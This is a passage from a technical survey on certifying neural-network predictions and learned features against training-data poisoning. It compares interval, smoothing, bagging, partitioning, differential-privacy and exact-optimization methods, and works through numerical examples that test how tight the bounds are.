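| FullCert (intervals) | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| Sosnin and colleagues (intervals and CROWN) | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| MIBP-Cert (exact within each step) | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

Exact constraints make no difference at the two smaller radii but help considerably at 0.01. The comparison with FullCert is not entirely fair, because its figures come from the earlier paper, which trained on 1,000 points instead of 100 and also required each prediction to stay the same under a shift in the test input. Those figures also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points at ε = 0.01. The comparison with Sosnin and colleagues is better evidence that the tighter constraints help.

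On real measurements, the certified radii depend heavily on the dataset. For breast cancer diagnosis from 30 features, with 369 training cases, MIBP-Cert certified 94 percent of test cases at ε = 0.001 and 51 percent at 0.01, compared with 83 and 38 percent for FullCert. For classifying two iris species from four features, MIBP-Cert certified all 25 test flowers at ε = 0.1 and 40 percent of them at 0.3.

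For images, the largest radius at which FullCert reports results is only ε = 0.0001. Lorenz and colleagues used this radius to train a small network, starting from random weights, to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens using 9,831 MNIST images. They certified about 60 percent of test images, where guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is about a fortieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Rounding to 8 bits can move a pixel by half a grey level, about 20 times the certified radius.

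MIBP-Cert can also describe changes that have no natural radius. In a health survey of 714 older adults, some people skipped questions about their mental health. Lorenz and colleagues let each missing answer take any valid value and proved that 98.6 percent of the test predictions could not change. They then allowed for people who had reported their mental health as one level better than it was, and the share fell to 91.5 percent. The test set has about 71 people, so one prediction might change in the first case and six in the second.

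Sosnin and colleagues handled larger datasets by training briefly with very large batches. They predicted household electricity use from about two million records, using a network of 50 hidden units trained for one pass through the data with batches of 10,000. Larger batches tightened the bound on the squared error because the same number of attacked points made up a smaller share of each batch. Increasing the network's width, its depth or the step size loosened the bound.

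Their image experiments certify only part of the network. In one, they trained a network on retinal scans without the rarest disease, then added scans of that disease and retrained only the final dense layers. Once the attacker could change the pixels of about 500 of the 6,000 scans in each batch by more than 0.02, the certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before retraining. In a similar experiment, they retrained the dense layers of a network that predicts steering angles from road images, with an attacker who could change only the labels.

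In both cases the convolutional layers stay frozen while the attacker is active, so their features have a fixed-input certificate of exactly zero. This holds only because the threat model treats the data from the first round of training as clean. The paper's MNIST experiment computes 32 PCA features from the images and lets the attacker flip labels. PCA doesn't use labels, so these features cannot change either, and the certificate concerns only the classifier on top.

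### Certificates from infinitely wide networks

Another approach replaces the network with a simpler model whose training is predictable. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs by comparing how the network's output at each responds to small changes in the weights. As the width of the hidden layers approaches infinity, training the network becomes equivalent to training a kernel method with this kernel held fixed and a convex loss.

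*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses this equivalence to treat the network as a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin between classes. The certificate then comes from a mixed-integer linear program, and the user must specify which training points the attacker may change and by how much (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). Sosnin and colleagues note that the guarantee is deterministic only for infinitely wide networks.

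This approach certifies predictions but is of little use for certifying learned features. The architecture determines the kernel and its corresponding features before training begins, so only the classifier on top of them depends on the training data. A finite encoder's features do change during training, and a feature certificate has to bound that change.

### Training as a dynamical system

Taheri and colleagues bound the outcome of training without following every weight. They treat the weights as the state of a system, the training data as its input, and each gradient step as the rule that produces the next state. A state is unsafe if the network's test accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount. They aim to find the largest perturbation for which training cannot end in an unsafe state.

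A barrier certificate, a tool from control theory, can bound the probability that training ends in an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) uses a function B(w, t) of the weights w and the training step t. We take B to be non-negative. It must be at most 1 − ρ at the starting weights and at least 1 at every unsafe state at the end of training. Its expected value must never rise during a step, whatever allowed perturbation the attacker uses. The expected final value of B is then at most 1 − ρ, so by Markov's inequality, training ends in an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − ρ. If ρ = 0.95, the accuracy stays above the threshold in at least 95 percent of training runs.

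Finding B for a real network is difficult. Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to act as B, using training runs on poisoned data. They use a result from convex optimization to show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the barrier conditions rarely fail on new runs. The method requires no knowledge of the original network's architecture. They report non-trivial certified budgets on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

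That guarantee is weaker than the theorem because it only limits how often the conditions fail on runs drawn from the same distribution as the examples. An attacker doesn't choose datasets at random and may find one of the rare failures. The interval methods give much smaller radii, but their guarantees hold for every allowed dataset.

The published certificates bound the loss of accuracy over a whole test set, so they don't certify features or even individual predictions. The theorem would allow both kinds of certificate, because the user decides which states are unsafe. One could define a state as unsafe if the features of a chosen input have moved by more than δ. A valid barrier would then give a probabilistic fixed-input certificate for those features.

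### Encoders trained without labels

Many encoders first learn from unlabelled data, in a stage called self-supervised pretraining, and other people then build classifiers on the encoders' features. Sosnin and colleagues describe their framework for supervised learning, but how far it extends to self-supervised pretraining depends on the loss.

The existing method applies almost unchanged to an autoencoder, which learns features by compressing an input and then reconstructing it. We can use the input as its own label and give both the same interval. The resulting bounds are sound but loose, because they let the two copies vary independently. In a one-weight version with the loss ½(wx − x)², w = 0.5 and x between 0.9 and 1.1, the true gradient lies in [−0.605, −0.405], while interval arithmetic gives [−0.715, −0.315]. This interval is twice as wide as the true range after one step, and the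 errors accumulate over later steps.

Contrastive pretraining is harder to certify because each image's gradient depends on the rest of the batch. The encoder is trained to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to other images in the batch, so a single poisoned image can change all b gradients. Adding up only the n largest increases is therefore no longer valid. A simple sound replacement is to bound each image's gradient over all allowed changes to the batch and add up all b increases. With 100 poisoned images in a batch of 10,000, the sum has 10,000 terms instead of 100, and most of the benefit of large batches may disappear. The clean and poisoned runs must also use the same random alterations, starting weights and data order.

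## Certifying features by adding noise or splitting the data

Interval methods follow the weights through every training step, which limits them to small networks and small ε. Randomized smoothing instead treats training as a black box. It adds random noise to the training set, trains a model, and averages the results over many such runs. Smoothing began as a defence against adversarial inputs, where it added noise to the input at test time. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, points out that the theory applies to any function, including the whole training procedure, so the noise can be added to the training set.

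### A bound that holds for every learner

Suppose the learned feature vector f_X(x) always has length at most 1. The smoothed feature is the average of f_{X+σZ}(x) over Z, where Z is a matrix with independent standard normal entries and σ is now the noise scale, not a singular value. Suppose also the attacker has a total budget η, so ‖X′ − X‖F ≤ η.

The noisy clean dataset and the noisy poisoned dataset follow two Gaussian distributions whose centres are at most η apart. Their total variation distance t is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. This difference is largest for the event that the noisy data lie closer to the clean centre than to the poisoned one. When the centres are η apart, this event has probability Φ(η/(2σ)) under the clean distribution and 1 − Φ(η/(2σ)) under the poisoned one, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so t = 2Φ(η/(2σ))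 − 1.

Two distributions at distance t can be sampled together so that the two samples are identical with probability 1 − t. Identical noisy datasets give identical features, if training also uses the same random seed. In the remaining cases the features are two vectors in the unit ball, which are at most 2 apart. The smoothed feature therefore changes by at most

δₓ = 2t = 2(2Φ(η/2σ) − 1).

This is a fixed-input certificate. The argument also works if the algorithm returns all n training features as one vector of length at most 1, which gives an in-sample certificate.

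No bound smaller than 2t holds for every learner. A learner could check which of the two centres is closer to the noisy data and return a unit vector u in one case and −u in the other. Its smoothed feature would then change by exactly 2t.

### Why more data makes the bound worse

Suppose σ = 1 and every point can move by up to ε = 0.01. With 10,000 points, η = √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 and the bound is 0.77. With 1,000,000 points, η = 10 and the bound is within about a millionth of 2, the largest change possible, so it is practically vacuous.

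A larger dataset makes the attack easier to detect despite the noise. Moving every point by 0.01 in the same direction moves the mean by 0.01. The noise in the mean has standard deviation 0.01 for 10,000 points but 0.001 for 1,000,000. With 1,000,000 points, a learner could therefore recognise the poisoned dataset almost every time and return the opposite feature. A black-box bound must cover such a learner.

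The worst-case sine for plain PCA stays the same as the dataset grows, provided the budget grows in proportion to the singular values. Suppose the points have standard deviation 1 along the last direction PCA keeps and 0.5 along the next. For 10,000 points, the two singular values are 100 and 50, and the exact formula for PCA gives a worst-case sine of 0.015. For 1,000,000 points, the singular values and the budget all grow tenfold, and the sine is still 0.015. The exact formula is therefore a better way to certify plain PCA than smoothing.

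Adding more noise lowers the bound but soon hides the data. Lowering the bound to 0.1 for 10,000 points requires σ of about 8, which is large for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Smoothing is much better suited to a limit on the total perturbation, or to a few points that each move a little. If an attacker can move 100 points by at most 0.1 each, η is 1 whether the dataset has 10,000 points or a million. But replacing just one of the greyscale images in the first section can raise η to 28, which makes the bound vacuous at σ = 1.

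### What a finite number of runs adds

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so the operator averages N runs. If one run changes, the average moves by at most 2/N. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent random variables, then implies that with probability at least 1 − α the computed average lies within

(1 + √(2 ln(1/α))) / √N

of the exact one. For α = 0.001 this is 0.047 with 10,000 runs and 0.149 with 1,000. The number of feature coordinates doesn't matter. A comparison of two computed averages, one clean and one poisoned, incurs the error twice, so the bound of 0.77 becomes 0.86 with 10,000 runs. As Rosenfeld notes for labels, a certificate based on sampling holds only with high probability, however many samples one takes.

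The runs can also tighten the bound. An event with probability β on the noisy clean data has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + η/σ) on the noisy poisoned data. Suppose the feature is within 0.05 of some point c in all but 0.1 percent of clean runs. If η = σ, it is more than 0.05 from c in at most 1.8 percent of poisoned runs. The clean average is then within 0.052 of c and the poisoned average within 0.087, so the two averages differ by at most 0.14 instead of 0.77. The operator has to choose c from separate runs and use an upper confidence limit for β. If η = 10σ, the bound is still vacuous.

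Training a model from scratch for each run takes a lot of computation, and Rosenfeld considers it infeasible for thousands of networks. He keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and retrains only a least-squares classifier, randomly flipping training labels as the noise. The score of a test input is then a weighted sum of the labels. A bound on the tail of that sum replaces sampling, which makes the certificate deterministic. On MNIST ones and sevens, certified accuracy was 75 percent against an attacker who flips 4 percent of the labels. The certificate covers the predicted label rather than the features, which never change in this threat model, provided the encoder was trained without labels the attacker can alter.

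### Aligning features before averaging

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so PCA might give an input the feature 0.8 in half the runs and −0.8 in the other half. The averaged feature is then close to 0, which makes it useless even though its certificate is still valid.

The trusted-input rule from the first section can fix the sign in every run. The trusted input must come from outside the training set, or the clean and poisoned versions of that set could use different trusted inputs. Identical noisy datasets could then give different features, which would break the proof.

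For k features at a time, it is easier to average the projection matrix UUᵀ, which is the same for every basis of the subspace. Two projection matrices differ by at most 1 in spectral norm, so their average over the noise changes by at most t. The top k eigenvectors of the averaged matrix then define a smoothed subspace. If that matrix has eigengap g and t is below g/2, the sin 2θ theorem from the PCA section gives

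sin 2θ ≤ 2t/g.

For η = σ and g = 0.9, the subspace turns by at most 29 degrees. Since g cannot exceed 1, this certificate stops working at η = 1.35σ even when all the runs agree.

For a neural encoder, one can average the matrix of inner products between the features of a fixed set of inputs. Rotating the features doesn't change these inner products, and perturbing the training data changes each averaged inner product by at most 2t. The averaged matrix is enough for clustering the inputs or for a kernel classifier, but it gives no coordinates for a new input.

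### Noise on small random bags

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with subsampling. Each model trains on a bag of k examples drawn at random with replacement, with fresh noise on every example. An f-divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and total variation is one of them. Their proof groups the possible bags by the number s of altered examples they contain. If the attacker can alter m of the n examples by at most ε each in Euclidean distance, then

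t ≤ Σ Pr(s) · (2Φ(ε√s/2σ) − 1),

where s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n.

They use such bounds to certify labels, but the bounds concern only the noisy datasets and hold whatever the learner does with that data. The smoothed features therefore change by at most 2t, as before.

This largely fixes the problem in the example with a million points. If every point moves, every bag has s = k altered examples, so ε√k replaces ε√n. The table still uses σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

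| Training examples per run | Distance between the centres | Bound on the feature change |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000, without bagging | 10 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The size of the full dataset no longer matters, but each model learns from only k noisy examples. For many encoders, 100 examples would be far too few.

When the attacker can alter only some examples, bagging helps even without noise, because many bags contain none of the altered examples. If 1 percent of the examples are altered, a bag of 100 contains at least one of them with probability 0.63. Rose and Oprea use bags of this size on MNIST with σ = 0.5. If each altered image can move by at most 1, the formula gives t = 0.48 instead of 0.63. If it can move by 2, t is 0.62, so the noise barely helps. Their experiments agree with this. A limit of 1 substantially increased the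 number of altered examples they could certify, while a limit of 2 gave nearly the same results as unlimited changes.

Their full threat model also lets the attacker change training labels and the test input, so it includes backdoor attacks. On MNIST ones and sevens, they let the attacker move each altered training image and the test image by up to 1. Certified accuracy was over 45 percent with 2 percent of the training set altered. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without bagging certified nothing useful when more than 0.5 percent was altered. Each MNIST ensemble contained 10,000 small networks. Rose and Oprea report these results only for predicted labels, not for features.

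### Splitting the data into separate parts

Partition aggregation, the voting defence from the first section, needs no noise. It trains one model on each of B disjoint parts of the data. An attacker who alters m examples in place changes at most m models, so the winning label stays the same if its lead is more than 2m votes. Many implementations assign examples to parts with a hash of their content. Altering an example can then move it to another part and affect two models, as Rose and Oprea note.

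If features lie in the unit ball, altering m of the models trained on the B parts changes the average feature by at most 2m/B. With 101 parts and 10 altered models, the bound is 0.20. This certificate is deterministic for a fixed input and has no sampling error, but the features need the same alignment as before.

A median can do better when the models agree. If the 101 clean values of a single feature are sorted, changing any 10 of them leaves the median between the original 41st and 61st values. If those are 0.31 and 0.33, the median stays in that interval, however large the attacker makes the changed values. When the median is taken separately for each coordinate, the possible changes add up. If each of 128 coordinates can move by up to 0.02, the bound on the vector's movement is 0.23 in Euclidean distance.

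The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all B feature vectors, avoids this growth. Let c be the clean geometric median, and suppose all the clean feature vectors lie within r of it. If the median moves by D, its distance to each unaltered vector exceeds that vector's distance to c by at least D − 2r, while for each altered vector it can be smaller by at most D. The new median has the smallest total distance, so (B − m)(D − 2r) ≤ mD, and for m < B/2

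D ≤ 2r(B − m)/(B − 2m).

For r = 0.05, B = 101 and m = 10, this is 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the average.

None of these bounds helps when every training point moves slightly, because every part then contains altered points. Partition aggregation suits datasets where some records have been replaced, since replacing even one record would exceed the change that any reasonable amount of added noise can certify against.

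### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what an algorithm publishes. A randomized algorithm M is (a, b) differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any event E,

Pr(M(X) ∈ E) ≤ eᵃ · Pr(M(X′) ∈ E) + b.

The parameters a and b are usually written ε and δ, but those letters have other meanings here. Applying the inequality to E and to its complement, with the datasets swapped, gives a total variation distance of at most t = (eᵃ − 1 + 2b)/(eᵃ + 1). A feature in the unit ball, averaged over the algorithm's randomness, therefore changes by at most 2t. If a = 0.1 and b is negligible, this bound is 0.10 for one replaced record. For m replaced records, a becomes ma and b also grows. The bound for ten records is 0.92 if b is still negligible.

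The guarantee still holds after any further computation that doesn't use the training data again, which *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* calls post-processing. So if PCA outputs a private subspace, the guarantee covers the projection of every fixed input onto it. It doesn't cover the projections of the training points, because computing those uses the raw data again.

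That paper certifies a feature map rather than a label. Its method takes the difference between every pair of data points, rescales it to length one (or shortens it to a fixed maximum), and computes its outer product with itself. It averages the resulting matrices, adds Gaussian noise, and keeps the leading eigenvectors. Because of the rescaling, an outlier can contribute only a direction, however far away it is. The experiments usually set the privacy parameters to a = 0.5 and b = 10⁻⁵. By the formula above, replacing one record can then change an averaged feature by 0.49, and replacing ten can change it by 1.97, so privacy alone protects against only a few replacements.

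Limiting the influence of each pair gives a better certificate. If all differences have length one and no privacy noise is added, the paper proves that sin θ ≤ 8α/g when an attacker arbitrarily replaces a fraction α of the records. Here θ is the largest angle by which the subspace turns, and g is the clean eigengap. At α = 0.05, the bound is informative only if g exceeds 0.4, which is demanding because the eigenvalues sum to 1.

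Counting the affected pairs more carefully gives a tighter bound. At most a fraction 2α of the pairs include a replaced record, and each of these pairs' matrices changes by at most 1 in spectral norm, so the average changes by at most 2α, half of what the paper allows. The sin 2θ theorem then gives sin 2θ ≤ 4α/g for α < g/4. With α = 0.05 and g = 0.25, the published bound is 1.6, while this one limits the angle to 27 degrees. The tighter bound also covers the private version if the clean and poisoned runs use the same noise draw and g is the eigengap of the noisy clean matrix.

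In the paper's simulations, 5 percent of the records were replaced with a distant cluster perpendicular to the two directions PCA should find. As the sample grew to 2,000 records, the error of the paper's private method fell, but the errors of two private methods based on the ordinary covariance matrix did not. The simulations tested only this attack, and the worst-case error could be much larger.

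### Few-shot classifiers on frozen embeddings

Replacing a training record matters most when the training set is small. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples, called support samples. The features come from a pretrained model such as CLIP, which embeds images and text in a common space. The attacker can replace any T support samples but cannot alter the pretrained model, so the embedding of a fixed input doesn't change, and the certificate covers the predicted label.

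For each class, the method measures the distances from the test embedding to the support embeddings, drops the few largest and smallest, and averages the rest. It combines this trimmed mean with the distance to an embedding of the class name. On Tiered-ImageNet with T = 3, its certified accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 70 percent for an earlier method that doesn't use the text. A variant smooths the encoder's inputs to handle attackers who can change each altered image only slightly. With T = 7, it certified 48 percent, while the comparison methods certified none.

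The trimmed mean is learned from the support set, so a bound on it is a feature certificate in the sense used here. Suppose a class has ten support samples at distances 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, and the method drops three at each end. The mean of the middle four is 0.55. An attacker who replaces one sample can shift the middle four by at most one place in the sorted list, so the mean stays between 0.45 and 0.65. The same attacker could raise an ordinary mean of the ten distances without limit unless the embeddings are bounded.

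## Testing how tight a certificate is

The interval from 0.45 to 0.65 for the trimmed mean is as narrow as possible. If an attacker replaces the support sample at distance 0.1 with one at 1.2, the middle four distances become 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their mean is exactly 0.65, the upper end of the interval. Most certificates come without such an attack, so the true worst case may be far below the certified value.

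### What "tight" can mean

The word "tight" covers three claims. The first is that some allowed perturbation of the dataset at hand attains the bound. The exact PCA angle under a total budget is tight in this sense. *FCert* (2024) proves a similar result for few-shot classifiers. If T* is the number of altered support samples it certifies against, some attack that alters T* + 1 samples changes the predicted label or produces a tie.

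A bound can also be tight as a formula, meaning that some dataset or learner attains it, though perhaps not the one in use. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves this for a vote among models trained on random subsamples. For any number of poisoned examples above the certified number, some learning algorithm is consistent with the measured vote shares and yet has a different winner or a tie when trained on some poisoned dataset. Certifying more therefore requires an assumption about the learner. The bound 2t for smoothed features is tight in the same way, but no practical encoder behaves like the learner that attains it.

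The third claim is that no other feature could be more stable on this dataset. A certificate can be exact for the feature it covers even if a different feature of the same data would hardly change under the same perturbation.

### Bracketing the worst case

The practical test is to attack the feature map and compare the largest feature change found with the certified bound. The true worst case lies between the two. If the certified bound is 0.10 and the attack reaches 0.05, the bound is at most twice as large as it needs to be. A wide gap can come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

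Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, used one algorithm to compute both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case training loss. The defender removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier, and the attacker may add points that the outlier rule accepts. The algorithm repeatedly finds the accepted point with the highest loss under the current model and updates the model to fit it better. Each model gives an upper bound, and the collected points form an attack that gives a lower bound. If the outlier rule is fixed and the loss is convex, the gap between the bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of added points grows.

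Their certificates for test error are approximate, because they assume that training and test losses are close and that removing outliers hardly affects the clean data. On MNIST ones and sevens, with added points equal to 30 percent of the clean data, their attacks raised the error to at most 4 percent, and the certified bound was 7 percent. That defence used the true class centres to detect outliers. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40 percent. The 7 percent bound applies only to the first defence, and an attack's error and a certified bound must refer to the same training procedure and the same attacker to show how tight the certificate is.

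*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* can close the gap between the best attack and the certificate on small problems. It writes the perturbation, all the training steps and the test as one optimization problem. Any feasible solution is an attack, and any proof by the solver that no solution exceeds some value is a certificate. On a toy dataset of 100 training points, with a linear model on nine polynomial features, the solver found an attack and proved it optimal within an hour for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, the certificate was still valid, but a gap remained between it and the best attack found. The looser step-by-step methods could not certify any accuracy above 0 percent in any of the paper's experiments.

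On a dataset of 80 iris flowers, tightening the constraints made the certificate improve faster but hardly helped the solver find attacks. A separate local search quickly found strong attacks by swapping a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retraining the model each time.

Closing the gap is hard even for linear models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the size of the smallest successful attack on one prediction is NP-complete in its setting, so it computes lower and upper bounds on that size instead. The lower bound is the certificate, since it rules out all smaller attacks. On the Census Income dataset, the lower bound was 0 for the median test point but above 500 for 5 percent of the points, so an average over test points would hide the useful certificates.

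### Attacking the two-clique example

In the graph section, two cliques of 100 points could gain up to 50 cross edges. Theorem 1 certified that the feature vector would change by at most 0.283, and the sharper argument lowered this bound to 0.100. Testing these bounds requires an actual dataset, such as 99 points at −1 on a line, one at 0, 50 at 11.5 and 50 at 12.5, with T = 10 and ε = 1. The pairs within T − 2ε = 8 form two separate cliques, and so do the pairs within T = 10. At T + 2ε = 12, the point at 0 gains edges to the 50 points at 11.5, and no other edges appear.

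The attacker moves the point at 0 to 1 and the 50 points at 11.5 to 10.5, which puts them 9.5 apart and creates all 50 edges between them. The new second eigenvector keeps the sum over edges small, so its entry for the point now at 1 is roughly the average of the neighbours' entries. That point has 99 neighbours with entries near 0.0707 and 50 with entries near −0.0707, so its own entry falls from 0.0707 to about (49/149) × 0.0707 = 0.023. The other entries hardly change, so the feature vector changes by about 0.05, which agrees with the exact value of 0.047 in the graph section.

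The search can be exhaustive on this dataset because there are only 51 possible graphs, up to relabelling. An attacker can add only the 50 edges that join the point at 0 to 50 other points, and those 50 points are interchangeable. The change grows with the number of added edges, so adding all 50 gives the exact worst case, 0.047. The published bound is six times this value, and the sharpened bound is about twice this value. The table breaks down the factor of six by cause.

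| Source of slack in Theorem 1 | Factor | Bound once removed |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality, although the clean feature vector is already v₂⁻ | 2.00 | 0.141 |
| Rounding up the distance between unit vectors | 1.41 | 0.100 |
| Estimating λ₂⁺ as 1 when it is 0.665 | 1.23 | 0.082 |
| Counting the cost of cross edges as if it arose inside the cliques | 1.72 | 0.047 |

The last factor comes from the central step of the proof, which bounds the new feature vector's cost inside the cliques by its total cost, 0.665. Only 0.224 of that total comes from edges inside the cliques, and the rest from cross edges. Every nonconstant direction inside a clique has eigenvalue 100, so the sine of the angle is √(0.224/100) = 0.047. An eigenvalue computation removes the third factor. The alternative bound from the sums cᵢ, which gave 0.071 here, avoids part of the last factor.

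The attack works because a single perturbation can bring all 50 points within T of the lone point. Other arrangements may not allow this, since the lone point can only move in one direction. For example, if the points lie in a plane, the 50 points could each be 11.98 from the lone point and spread over an angle of 38 degrees. Every pair is within 12, so G⁺ contains all 50 edges. But if the lone point moves 1 towards the middle of the group and the two outermost points each move 1 towards it, they are still 10.04 away from it, which is more than T. No allowed perturbation joins the lone point to both. Someone who evaluates the eigenvector on G⁺ without moving any points may therefore report an impossible attack.

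The same line of 200 points shows that a feature can have an exact bound without being a good feature. With T = 5 instead of 10, the graphs at T − 2ε = 3 and T + 2ε = 7 each consist of two separate cliques, so Theorem 1 certifies a change of 0. Even an exact certificate of 0.047 for the feature with T = 10 would therefore be far from the best that this dataset allows.

### If any robust feature exists

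Theorem 4 of Garg and colleagues compares the spectral feature with every other feature. Suppose that some function F*, from any method, is (ε, δ) robust for X and satisfies the variance condition and the reordering requirement. Then the spectral feature with T = 2ε/3 is (ε/6, δ′) robust up to sign, where

δ′ = δ √(8(d_ε + 1) / (λ₃ − λ₂)).

Here d_ε is the largest number of neighbours of any point at threshold ε, and the eigenvalues belong to the graph at threshold ε/3. The spectral feature withstands a perturbation only a sixth as large, and its change may be larger by the factor under the root.

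When points move by at most ε/6, the bracketing graphs for T = 2ε/3 have thresholds ε/3 and ε. Theorem 1 then bounds the change by 2√2·√(λ₂(ε)/(λ₃ − λ₂)), where λ₂(ε) is the second eigenvalue at threshold ε. The proof drops the λ₂ that is subtracted in the numerator. It remains to show that λ₂(ε) is small if F* exists.

Let vᵢ be the value that F* gives to xᵢ. After subtracting the mean, these values have length one, so they are a candidate for the second eigenvector, and

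λ₂(ε) ≤ Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over the edges at threshold ε.

A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. For any matching in this graph, the attacker can swap the two points at the ends of each edge. Every point moves by at most ε, so F* may change by at most δ. The swaps only reorder the dataset, so the feature values swap too. Garg and colleagues conclude that Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over the matching is at most δ².

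Vizing's theorem states that the edges of any graph with maximum degree Δ can be coloured with at most Δ + 1 colours so that edges that meet have different colours (*Vizing's Theorem in Deterministic Almost-Linear Time*, 2025). Each colour is then a matching, so the edges at threshold ε split into at most d_ε + 1 matchings. This gives λ₂(ε) ≤ (d_ε + 1)δ², which completes the proof.

The published proof includes each swap once, but a swap changes two entries of the feature vector by |vᵢ − vⱼ| each. The squared change is therefore 2Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², so Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over a matching is at most δ²/2. The extra factor of two under the root turns the 8 into a 4 and lowers δ′ by a factor of √2. Adding angles instead of distances in Theorem 1 turns the 4 into a 2.

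The proof depends on the reordering requirement. Without it, F* could depend only on position in the list, with δ = 0. The theorem would then certify that the spectral feature never changes on any dataset with a positive gap, which is false.

Swaps also provide a quick attack on an in-sample certificate. An attacker can find a matching among the pairs of points within ε of each other and swap the points in each matched pair. This changes the features by √(2Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²), which can be calculated from the features already computed, without retraining. An edge colouring gives d_ε + 1 matchings to try. The attack works only if the learner ignores the order of the data, so it doesn't apply to an encoder trained in a fixed order. It also can't test a fixed-input certificate, because swapping points leaves the learned map unchanged.

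### From the theorem to an impossibility result

The contrapositive of Theorem 4 gives a lower bound on δ for every feature that meets the conditions on F*. If an attack that moves points by at most ε/6 changes the spectral feature by a, up to sign, then no such feature can be (ε, δ) robust with δ below a divided by √(8(d_ε + 1)/(λ₃ − λ₂)).

If the largest degree is 100 and the gap is 0.1, the factor is √(8 × 101/0.1), or about 90. Since a is at most √2, even an attack that destroys the spectral feature rules out only features with δ below √2/90 ≈ 0.016. Counting both ends of each swap lowers the factor to 64 and raises this limit to 0.022. With angles added as well, the limit is 0.031.

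High-dimensional data make the factor much larger. The gap at threshold ε/3 is at most twice the largest degree at that threshold, so the published factor is at least about 2√(d_ε/d_(ε/3)). For points spread evenly through a 10-dimensional region, a ball of radius ε contains about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as many points as a ball of radius ε/3. The factor is then at least about 490, and the theorem cannot rule out any δ above 0.003.

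The result also does not cover features that are robust only up to sign. The theorem allows a sign flip for the spectral feature but not for F*. If F* could flip sign after a swap, the values at the two ends of an edge could be nearly opposite, and the bound on the matching would fail.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbourhood graph needs some structure at the relevant threshold, and that this would often require an extremely large dataset. They call the bound "mainly of theoretical interest at this point." Their graph on 11,000 MNIST images uses T = 9, which corresponds to ε = 13.5 in Theorem 4. That is nearly half the greatest possible distance between two such images, which is 28. One conference reviewer found the paper's bounds "very loose" and asked whether they were useful at all.

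The middle of the proof gives a more useful limit than the theorem. With both ends of each swap counted, it shows that every feature that meets the conditions on F* has

δ ≥ √(2λ₂(ε) / (d_ε + 1)).

This limit doesn't depend on the spectral feature, the gap or the smaller threshold. For 10,000 points evenly spaced on a line of length 1 and ε = 0.01, the largest degree is 200 and λ₂(ε) is about 0.033, so no such feature can have δ below 0.018. Using each point's position as the feature, centred and scaled to satisfy the variance condition, gives δ of at most 0.035, which is within a factor of two of the smallest possible value. The published factor for the same data is about 660, so Theorem 4 can only rule out δ below 0.002.

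The direct limit still requires points that lie close together, because if the graph at threshold ε is disconnected, λ₂(ε) is 0 and so is the limit. This happens for the two groups on the line at ε = 1, where the feature with T = 5 does have δ = 0.

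## What a training-data certificate implies for adversarial inputs

Garg and colleagues wanted features that resist adversarial inputs, but their Theorem 1 gives an in-sample certificate against changes to the training data. Such a certificate sometimes also covers adversarial inputs, depending on how the features use the data.

### Fixed and learned feature maps

If someone chooses the function f before seeing any data, moving the training points doesn't change f, so an in-sample certificate only compares f(xᵢ) with f(xᵢ′). The attacker can pick the worst position for each point separately. If gᵢ is the largest change in f that a move of at most ε from xᵢ can cause, the largest total change is √(Σgᵢ²). An in-sample certificate of δ is therefore equivalent to a bound of δ/√n on the root mean square of the gᵢ. With 10,000 points and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0005, or 5 percent of the typical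 feature size of 0.01. If the points are a random sample that played no part in the choice of f, the root mean square over them also estimates the root mean square over new inputs.

This equivalence does not hold for a learned map. Suppose the training data are two equal groups of numbers, one well above zero and one well below, and p is the training point nearest to x. The learned feature f_X(x) is sin(1000(x − p)) plus 1/√n if p is positive, or minus 1/√n if p is negative. Each training point is its own nearest point, so its sine term is zero. Small movements of the training points therefore change none of their features, and the in-sample certificate is 0. But an adversary who moves an input 0.0016 away from a training point changes its feature by about 1.

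This map has no useful fixed-input certificate, because p moves with the training data. When a map has both kinds of certificate, they do limit adversarial inputs near a training point. Let X′ be the dataset in which xᵢ has moved to x′ and every other point has stayed put. Then

|f_X(x′) − f_X(xᵢ)| ≤ |f_X(x′) − f_X′(x′)| + |f_X′(x′) − f_X(xᵢ)|.

The fixed-input certificate at x′ bounds the first term on the right, and the in-sample certificate bounds the second. Both have to cover only datasets in which a single point moves, so they can be much smaller than certificates for n moving points.

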